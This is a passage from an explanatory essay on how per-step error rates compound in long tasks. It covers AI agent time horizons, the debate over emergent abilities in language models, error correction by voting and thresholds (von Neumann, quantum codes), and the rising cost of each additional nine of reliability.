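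The mixture also affects how suddenly an improving agent becomes useful. With a constant hazard rate, the 50% time horizon has to grow about 22-fold to raise success on tasks of a given length from 10% to 90%, compared with about 170-fold on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. But if the low k comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, that slow rise describes only the average. Cutting both error rates in the example by a factor of ten raises average success on 50-step tasks from 51% to 89%, and success on the hard tasks alone from 8% to 78%.

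## How abrupt the change looks on different measures and over time

Success on 1,000-step tasks rises abruptly when plotted against accuracy per step. A machine with 99% accuracy per step completes 0.004% of these tasks, one with 99.9% completes 37%, and one with 99.99% completes 90%. Success stays close to zero below 99.5% accuracy, so nearly the whole rise takes place in the last half of a percentage point. The same figures form a gentle S-shaped curve if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the error rate, so that every halving of the error rate takes up the same width.

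If engineers keep cutting the error rate by the same proportion each year, the logarithmic axis is the better guide to how the change will unfold, because equal distances along it correspond to equal periods of time. A steadily doubling time horizon implies this pattern if the hazard rate is constant during a task, since the horizon then doubles whenever the error rate halves.

### The width of the transition

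Suppose the transition on a task runs from 10% success to 90%. Under the formula p^n, the success rate is close to exp(−m), where m is the average number of errors per task. At 10% success, m is ln 10, or about 2.30. At 90%, it is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The error rate therefore has to fall about 22-fold, which is 4.5 halvings or 1.3 nines. The number of steps cancels out of this ratio because it is the same before and after.

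| Steps in the task | Accuracy at 10% success | Accuracy at 90% success | Gain in percentage points | Fall in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 98.95% | 19.5 | 20-fold |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.89% | 2.2 | 22-fold |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.989% | 0.22 | 22-fold |
| 10,000 | 99.977% | 99.9989% | 0.022 | 22-fold |

Measured in percentage points of accuracy, the transition gets about ten times narrower whenever the task gets ten times longer. Measured in halvings, it hardly changes. (The ten-step task differs slightly because exp(−m) is less exact when errors are common.)

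When the error rate halves, the new success rate is the square root of the old one. Starting from 10%, successive halvings give 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. A single halving adds at most 25 percentage points, when it raises success from 25% to 50%.

The start of the transition looks more sudden than the end. Halving the machine's per-step error rate twice raises its success rate from 0.01% to 10%. At 0.01%, someone who tries it on 50 tasks will almost certainly see it fail all of them. Going from 90% to 99% takes 3.4 halvings.

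The flatter curves that fit METR's data better imply a wider transition. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, going from 10% to 90% success takes 4.45 / 0.6, or about 7.4, doublings of the time horizon. METR's logistic curve gives nearly the same answer. Its slope is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of success when the task length halves or the horizon doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's main set of tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Going from 10% success (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (9 to 1) multiplies the odds by 81, which takes ln 81 / 0.6, or about 7.3, doublings.

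### From doublings to months

The length of the transition in months is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. METR found doubling times of two to six months for software, mathematics contests and science questions, but about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR (2026) found that the trend for software and research tasks since 2019 was one doubling every 196 days. The table applies both widths to doubling times of 3.6 months, 196 days and about 20 months.

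| Doubling time | Transition with a constant hazard rate | Transition on the flatter curves |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16 months | 26–27 months |
| 196 days | 29 months | 4 years |
| 20 months | 7 years | 12 years |

Individual models can have even flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The two are 3.4 doublings apart, compared with 1.6 under a constant hazard rate. On a logistic curve through both points, a full transition would take about 11 doublings, or more than three years at the fast pace. The estimate is noisy, though, because METR had few long tasks.

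If the flatness comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, a firm that wants an agent for one kind of job may see the change take closer to 16 months than 26.

Some figures also come from real work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% by the autumn. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If the hazard rate is constant, each gain means that the error rate fell by slightly less than half. On METR's average slope, each gain corresponds to about two doublings of the horizon. On either curve, a full transition at this speed would take roughly two to three years.

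OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress. Success rates also varied widely around the average. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests exaggerate the pace of progress. Between June and October, he writes, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He thinks tests exaggerate because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ones. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities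 are also becoming harder to measure. The 16 months are therefore best read as how long the transition takes on uniform, well-defined tasks while progress is fast.

### When a transition counts as abrupt

Whether 16 months is abrupt depends on how often people check and how long they take to respond. A firm might test an agent on one of its jobs every January while the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time in the first test, a constant hazard rate implies 63% in the next. Managers who plan by the year would see a jump. Tests every three months would show 1%, 8%, 23%, 44% and 63%, giving them two or three warnings before the agent succeeded about half the time. On the Weibull curve, the two annual tests would show 1% and 32%.

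Hiring and training take longer. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a thousandfold during a three-year degree, which is enough for a full transition on either curve. Employers can stop recruiting for a job within a few months, but people already training for it can't adjust as quickly.

Legislation can be just as slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, 39 months later. At the fast pace, machines could go from nearly always failing a task when officials drafted such a law to nearly always completing it by the time the law applied. If horizons doubled every 196 days, this would still be true with a constant hazard rate, but on the flatter curves the law would apply before the transition was over.

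### The debate about emergent abilities

AI researchers had a similar dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper gives dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion.

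Another of their examples shows how such a pattern can mislead forecasters. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

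Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. They assumed that a model's loss on each token (a measure of how little probability it gives the right one) falls smoothly as the model grows. If an answer counts only when all of its L tokens are right, accuracy is then about p^L, the compounding formula with tokens in place of steps. For a five-digit answer, treating each digit as one token, it gives these results:

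| Accuracy per digit | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The middle column stays low and then shoots up, while the number of wrong digits falls in direct proportion to the gain in accuracy.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from GPT-3 models of different sizes, and scored each answer in two ways. When the whole answer had to be right, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly on answers of four or five digits. Performance improved smoothly with size when the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer.

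They also generated more test problems, because a test of 100 problems can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. With enough problems, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

Gaps between model sizes can make a jump look sharper still. The four models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. If the error rate fell in proportion to size, a full 22-fold transition would fit between those two models, and a chart would show only its beginning and end.

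Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scores: an exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice mark that depends only on which option the model rates most likely. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared. They also made image-recognition networks that improved smoothly on single pictures seem to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a network classified several pictures correctly.

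### Replies to the mirage argument

The argument is convincing for arithmetic but less so for other abilities. Wei and colleagues had already judged exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because some classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, showed the same pattern. The Brier score removed the pattern for LaMDA, but it does not always do so. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) examined models at successive points in their training on two large multiple-choice tests. Both the Brier score and the probability that the model gave the right answer began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. In that case the ability itself starts to improve at a threshold, even when measured with smoother scoring.

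*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps automatically. The rule divides the total range of scores by the typical change between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergent despite the final jump. Compounding alone would not easily explain such results, because the per-step error rate would have to fall by about 30% to raise success from 10% to 20%, but by a factor of 15 to raise it from 20% to 90%. The objection does not affect the 92% figure, which came from Wei's list rather than this rule.

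Real jumps could also have other causes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and others that models learn many small, separate skills. A task that needs several of them would become possible only when a model had learned the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this could explain some abilities while scoring explains others, and they say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities.

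Recent work has not settled the question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a sharp rise in test scores proves little, so it looks for abrupt changes in continuous measurements of a model's internal workings. It reports finding some, but only in small models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the mirage argument is about predictability. If people call an ability emergent because they could not foresee it, they no longer have that reason once a score lets them foresee it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergence as one of the most interesting effects of scale, but describes its suddenness as contested.

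Another reply is that the mathematics is right but all-or-nothing scoring is not a distortion. Someone who needs the total of an invoice has no use for an answer with four of its five digits right, so the exact-match score measures what matters to them, and its steep rise is a real change in what the model can do for them. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score depends on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether people's judgements have such thresholds. How sharply a machine's value rises with its success rate is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of its failures.

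The smoother scores are still useful as an early warning. A forecaster who knows how often a model gets one digit right can estimate how often it will get five right, long before it produces many correct five-digit answers. This is harder for abilities that have no obvious steps to count. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the models' scores were still close to chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

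## Building reliable work from unreliable steps

The formula p^n gives the chance that no step goes wrong. A machine can complete tasks much more often than this if something catches its wrong steps in time to redo them. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the machine repeats each rejected step until the checker accepts it. At 99% per-step accuracy, about one accepted step in 1,000 is then wrong instead of one in 100, so success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. This requires only about 1% more attempts, plus the checks themselves. In general, a checker that catches a share c of the errors makes the longest feasible task about 1 / (1 − c) times as long.

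How often the work is checked matters. If the only check comes at the end of the task, the machine has to start over after any error. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task then takes 2.7 full attempts on average, which may be acceptable, but a 1,000-step task takes about 23,000. With a perfect check after every step, the machine would repeat only the failed steps and finish the 1,000-step task in about 1,010 steps.

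### Majority voting

When nobody can check an answer, several judges can vote on it. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For three such judges with accuracy p, the majority's accuracy is 3p² − 2p³. When the error rate e is small, the majority's error rate is about 3e², so three votes reduce a 1% error rate to 0.03%. Voting at every step would raise success on a 100-step task from 37% to 97%, for three times the work.

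On a yes-or-no question, majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35% of the time. If nine such judges vote in groups of three and the groups then vote, the result is right only 28% of the time. With nine judges who are each right 90% of the time, the same procedure is right 99.8% of the time. The threshold can be below 50% on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong votes may be split among several answers, and the right answer only has to get more votes than any other.

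### Von Neumann's threshold

The part that counts the votes can also fail. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer could work reliably if all its parts were faulty, including those that corrected errors. He showed that it could, provided the parts' error rate was low enough.

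One of his basic components takes three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them say, but it malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The next layer of components takes these outputs as its inputs, and so on. If ε is below 1/6, the error rate of a mostly correct signal settles at a stable level, which is about 11% for components that malfunction 8% of the time. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, the same as guessing, however accurate the signal was at first.

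The figure of 1/6 applies to the best case, in which a component's three inputs are all supposed to be the same. For networks in general, von Neumann's first construction required an error rate below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for every additional step between input and output. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

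His second construction needed far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of many wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7% do. Extra components repeatedly push the bundles back towards one extreme or the other. With parts that malfunction 0.5% of the time, an operation fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, 0.3% with 2,000, and three times in ten billion with 10,000. (These are a later editor's recalculations, which differ slightly from the original figures.) If the parts malfunction 1.07% of the time or more, the failure rate stays above a fixed level no matter how many wires each bundle has.

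This is a true threshold, which the formula p^n doesn't have. Without error correction, slightly better parts always give a slightly better chance of success. Error correction can achieve any desired reliability, but only if the parts are better than the threshold. The break is sharp only if the number of parts is unlimited, because for any fixed bundle size the failure rate still varies smoothly with the quality of the parts.

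### The threshold in quantum computers

Quantum computers are a current example. They store information in qubits, which are easily corrupted by heat, vibration and other disturbances. The best machines with many qubits have only recently reduced the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation to about one in a thousand, but many applications need a rate below one in ten billion. Engineers therefore spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones so that a few errors do not destroy it, although each added qubit can also fail.

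For the most common designs, the error rate of the logical qubit is roughly proportional to

(e / e_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where e is the error rate of the physical parts, e_th is the threshold and d, the code distance, measures the size of the design. Each increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by e_th / e. If e is above the threshold, this ratio is less than one and a larger design does worse, which makes the encoding "self defeating", as *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, puts it. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives a threshold of about 0.7–1.1% for the surface code, a widely used design.

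Experiments have produced results on both sides of the threshold. In the early runs described in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), the physical error rate was high, and the larger code had a higher logical error rate than the smaller one. Google Quantum AI and collaborators reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) that each increase in code size cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. When they deliberately added errors, this advantage shrank and finally reversed. Harvard physicists have since passed the threshold with a machine that uses neutral atoms, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025).

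Quantinuum, a company that uses trapped ions, has gone much further below the threshold. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports 550 logical errors per million rounds of correction with 13 qubits, 38 with 37 qubits and about 5 with 73 qubits. The error rate fell roughly 12-fold with each increase in size. The 73-qubit figure is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each.

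Crossing the threshold does not by itself make a machine useful. Suppose engineers want to cut the logical error rate of the smallest surface code, which has 17 qubits, by a factor of a million. The formula gives these requirements:

| Physical error rate | Reduction per increase in size | Qubits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% below the threshold* | 1.1-fold | 172,000 |
| Half the threshold | 2-fold | 3,700 |
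| One twelfth of the threshold | 12-fold | 450 |

*More exactly, 1/1.1 of the threshold.

What is possible in principle changes abruptly at the threshold, but the price starts out prohibitive and then falls smoothly as the parts improve.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The language models that earlier researchers tested could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but failed almost completely with more.

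Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. No call saw the earlier conversation, so a history of mistakes could not build up and cause self-conditioning.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and, as the worst case, all its wrong answers are the same. The odds that any one vote is right are 99 to 1, and the odds that the first answer to lead by k is right are 99^k to 1. A task of s steps then succeeds with probability

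(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With a lead of three, the system makes one wrong decision in about 970,000. It averages about one error over a million steps, so it completes the task about 36% of the time. With a lead of four, it makes one wrong decision in 96 million and completes the task about 99% of the time. The average number of votes per step rises only from 3.1 to 4.1.

Voting also narrows the range of error rates over which a long task goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. Without voting, the error rate per step has to fall 22-fold to raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%. With a lead of three votes, it has to fall only 2.8-fold, from about 1.3% to 0.47% for a million steps. If the lead stays fixed while the model improves, success therefore rises much more suddenly than p^n predicts.

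But users can increase the lead by collecting more votes instead of waiting for a better model. The table shows what it would take to complete a million-step task 90% of the time.

| Per-step accuracy | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | 20,100 |

Every model in the table would be useless for this task without voting. With voting, a model that makes ten times as many errors costs about two and a half times as much to use, if each vote costs the same. Usefulness then depends on both accuracy and the price of a vote, and it increases gradually as accuracy rises or the price falls.

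The cost also grows manageably with the length of the task. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. At 99% accuracy, a million steps need a lead of four and a billion need a lead of five, so a task 1,000 times as long costs about 1,250 times as much. This works only if the system votes on small pieces. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because two long sequences of moves seldom match exactly.

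They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before answering. More advanced models had similar error rates but cost much more for this purpose. They chose a lead of three after estimating the error rate on a random sample of moves. The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both suggested an error. The model's error rate was around one in 1,000 for short answers but about 10% for answers over 700 tokens. The full run contained no errors.

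The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers put a complete plan in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. They knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate cheaply before paying for the full run. A few numbers contained all the information the next call required, and each step had one correct answer, so software could count identical votes. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to find out whether language models could carry out a very long task.

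### When errors occur together

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers had proposed having separate teams each write a version of a critical program and letting the versions vote on the output. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They then ran every version on a million random test cases.

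Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed at once. In a later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers reported that single versions failed on 7 tests in 10,000 on average, and groups of three on 4 in 100,000. Voting therefore cut failures about 17-fold, but the formula 3e² implies that it would have cut them nearly 500-fold if they had been independent.

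Defenders of the method blamed the students' casual programming and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students' programs failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, written with methods closer to the critics', whose results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. In that study, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, which is about twice the rate 3e² predicts, so the penalty from correlated failures varies a good deal.

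Independently written programs can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose a model is always right on 99% of steps, but on the rest it is right only 40% of the time and tends to give the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 99.4%, but on the hard steps, voting until one answer leads by four votes would reduce its accuracy from 40% to about 16%, and requiring a larger lead would reduce it further. An average error rate is therefore not enough to establish that voting will work.

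Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem even in their uniform puzzle. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The number was much higher when they accepted very long answers and used software to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers reduced it, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that votes are less likely to share the same errors.

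Quantum computers have a similar problem. Google Quantum AI found that using a larger error-correcting code stopped helping once the error rate had fallen to about one in ten billion. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits together, and the researchers did not know why.

Such rare shared failures are also hard to rule out in advance. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can confirm that separately written programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. The question matters in practice again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. Versions written by one model may share even more faults than those written by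 27 students.

### Steps that are hard to undo or check

Retrying works only if the machine can undo a wrong step. An agent can rewrite a paragraph repeatedly, but it may not be able to recall a payment or an email. Checking or voting has to happen before steps like these, which doesn't help if a mistake can be detected only from its consequences.

A system with a safe way to stop needs less redundancy. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. If each program were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree about 2% of the time and both be wrong 0.01% of the time. A disagreement doesn't show which program is right, but stopping the trains is safe either way. In other settings, the machine can pass the case to a person. An interceptor program has no safe fallback, because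 failing to launch may be as bad as launching by mistake.

Checking helps most when it is much easier than doing the work. A program can verify a long mathematical proof line by line even if finding the proof took months. But judging whether a business plan is sound may take as much skill as writing it, and a model that can't write a good plan may also fail to recognise a bad one. Software testing has the same weakness. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. They suggest that the people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as the programmers.

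Voting on open-ended work is difficult too. Two good plans may have nothing in common, so a person or program has to decide which answers count as the same, and that decision can also be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their million-step result concerns only carrying out a plan. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models split the problem into smaller parts and vote on how to split it, with promising results. They leave open how many important tasks can be split into steps that a model usually gets right.

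## What each additional nine of reliability costs

An online service with 99.9% availability can be down for 8.8 hours a year. At 99.99% it can be down for 53 minutes, and each further nine cuts the allowed downtime by a factor of ten.

| Availability | Nines | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 2 | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 | 53 minutes |
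| 99.999% | 5 | 5.3 minutes |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 32 seconds |

An operator allowed 8.8 hours of downtime a year can call an engineer and wait for a repair. If the limit is five minutes, software has to detect and repair most faults before anyone could log in. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, uses the same scale but warns that minutes of downtime are usually not a useful measure for a service spread across the world.

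The earlier estimates of how long a transition takes are based on the assumption that error rates will keep halving at a steady pace. That will happen only if developers can keep paying for each additional nine of reliability.

### Equal work or ten times the work

Karpathy described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. The Technium's *The March of Nines* calls this rule workplace folklore and also describes a harsher one, in which each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the last.

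A firm that spends the same amount each year will improve at very different rates under the two rules. If every nine costs the same, its failure rate falls exponentially, as it does when time horizons double steadily. If each nine costs ten times more than the last and the second takes a year, the third will take ten years and the fourth a hundred.

Karpathy's recollection can't be used to choose between them, because he did not say how long each nine took. His figures average 20 to 30 months per nine. At METR's doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, each nine would take about five and a half years, so the two estimates probably measure different things or cover different periods.

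### What tests of machines show

Engineers have better records of a narrower process, in which they run a machine until it fails, fix the cause and run it again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces reliability-growth modelling to a pattern Duane noticed in 1964 in such tests of aircraft accessories. In his model, the mean time between failures is proportional to T^a, where T is the total test time and a is the growth slope. Adding a nine means making the time between failures ten times longer, which requires 10^(1/a) times as much total test time.

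*Power law (Duane) model*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical industry range for reliability growth slopes. At a slope of 0.6, each additional nine multiplies the cumulative testing required by 46. The multiple is 100 at a slope of 0.5 and about 2,000 at 0.3.

The handbook works through a 1,500-hour test with ten failures. The first five came within 389 hours, and the other five took nearly 1,100 hours more. The estimated slope is 0.52, and the estimated time between failures at the end of the test is 310 hours. With so few failures, the 80% confidence interval is wide, from 158 to 549 hours. If the same slope continued, a single machine would have to run for almost 15 years to increase the time between failures tenfold, to 3,100 hours.

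Software gives similar results. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports data from debugging a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew 11.7-fold while the mean time to failure grew only 3.65-fold, a slope of about 0.53. Littlewood attributes such diminishing returns to two effects that reinforce each other. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs improve reliability less, and as the program fails less often, engineers wait longer to find each remaining fault.

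Adams (1984) estimated how often each fault in nine IBM software products would cause trouble for a customer, and found that the rates varied widely. In most of the products, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class and would each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that few other studies have usage data. Adams had such data because IBM charged customers for machine time.

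Adams's figures for one product make it possible to calculate how its reliability would grow if IBM had repaired every fault perfectly the first time it appeared anywhere:

| Total use by all customers | Failure rate compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% |
| 50 years | 14% |
| 500 years | 3.4% |
| 5,000 years | 0.3% |

The first tenfold improvement takes about 95 years of use, and the second comes after about 2,000 years in total. Early in the table, the slope is close to 0.5, even though the calculation assumes perfect repairs. Having far more rare faults than common ones is enough to produce this slope.

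These are years of machine time, however, and 2,000 customers running the program all day would accumulate 2,000 such years in one calendar year. Widely used products can therefore gain nines that would be impractical to achieve in a laboratory, provided customers tolerate the failures in the meantime. Adams concluded that, after a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer would do better to leave most remaining faults alone until they caused trouble, partly because repairs can introduce new faults.

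### How both cost rules can be right

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "work", which can mean repairing faults or finding them. Brady, Anderson and Ball explain in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* why testing becomes so slow in large programs. A fault that makes a share ε of tests fail has a chance of about exp(−εt) of going undetected through t tests, so on average it contributes ε × exp(−εt) to the failure rate after those tests. This contribution is largest, at about 0.37/t, when ε is 1/t. Testers have probably already found much more common faults, and much rarer ones seldom cause a failure.

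When a program contains faults of many different sizes, its total failure rate falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant and t is the number of tests run so far. Each additional nine therefore requires ten times as many tests in total, but about the same number of repairs, because about 2.3k faults are found between test t and test 10t whatever the value of t.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which five repairs to one program cut its chance of failing on a given input from 98% to 0.08%. On a curve fitted to these data, each repair divides the failure rate by about four, so each additional nine takes between one and two repairs. Each fault also takes about four times as long to appear as the one before.

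Early in a project, failures come quickly and engineers spend their time on repairs, so each nine may well cost about as much as the last. Karpathy's rule is therefore plausible for the first few nines. It becomes less plausible later, when failures are so rare that engineers mostly wait for them and finding them is the main expense.

Larger fleets can postpone that point. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, an essay by strangecosmos, quotes the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke as saying that every week or month his company's cars meet a situation that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime.

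Growth curves also depend on how engineers test. The National Research Council observes that a machine that improves during cold-weather tests may do worse when next tested in hot weather, even though it has fewer faults. The slopes may not carry over to language models, because a training run changes many behaviours at once, for better or worse, rather than repairing one fault at a time as a programmer does.

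### Cheaper nines from a different design

Duane's curve describes machines that became more reliable through continued use of the same methods. The Technium therefore goes too far when it argues that each additional nine needs a new method or a new way of organising the work. But a change of design can take much less effort than continuing with the same methods.

Engineers can, for example, put three copies of a flight computer in separate housings, with separate power supplies and electrical isolation, so that a physical breakdown in one seldom affects the others. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each copy fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Tripling the hardware therefore adds about three and a half nines. At a slope of 0.5, the same gain through testing and repair would take about 11 million times as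 much testing. Software remains the difficult part because extra copies do not protect against a design fault that all three share.

Littlewood describes another approach at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system for shutting down the reactor runs on 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed exactly when the main system did, the two would fail together at most once in a million demands, as long as whether the backup has a fault is unrelated to whether the main system fails. The backup adds two nines because it is simple enough that engineers can realistically hope to prove it perfect.

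### When to stop buying nines

A firm can sometimes afford an additional nine that isn't worth its cost. Komodor's *The AI-Empowered Site Reliability Engineer*, an article from a software vendor, gives the example of a service worth $1 million, where improving reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. The next nine would be worth $90. For a service worth $1 billion, the figures would be $900,000 and $90,000, so larger firms can justify more nines.

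The same article puts the background error rate of internet providers at 0.01% to 1%. If a user's own connection fails 0.1% of the time, raising the service from 99.9% to 99.99% reduces the failures the user sees from about 0.2% to 0.11%. Another nine reduces them only to 0.101%, a difference nobody would notice.

Reliability also competes with other improvements. According to Google's handbook, as quoted in Merscher's *SRE book notes*, more reliability past a certain point makes a service worse for its users because it slows the release of new features and raises their cost. In ACM Queue (2017), Google engineers described an internal target of 99.99% as the "sweet spot" for many services.

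This reasoning applies when every failure does the same small amount of harm, so that each nine is worth a tenth of the one before. Long tasks are different because the chance of completing a 1,000-step task stays close to zero until accuracy per step passes about 99.5%. An agent's developers may therefore have to pay for several nines before they earn money from any of them.

### The cost of proof

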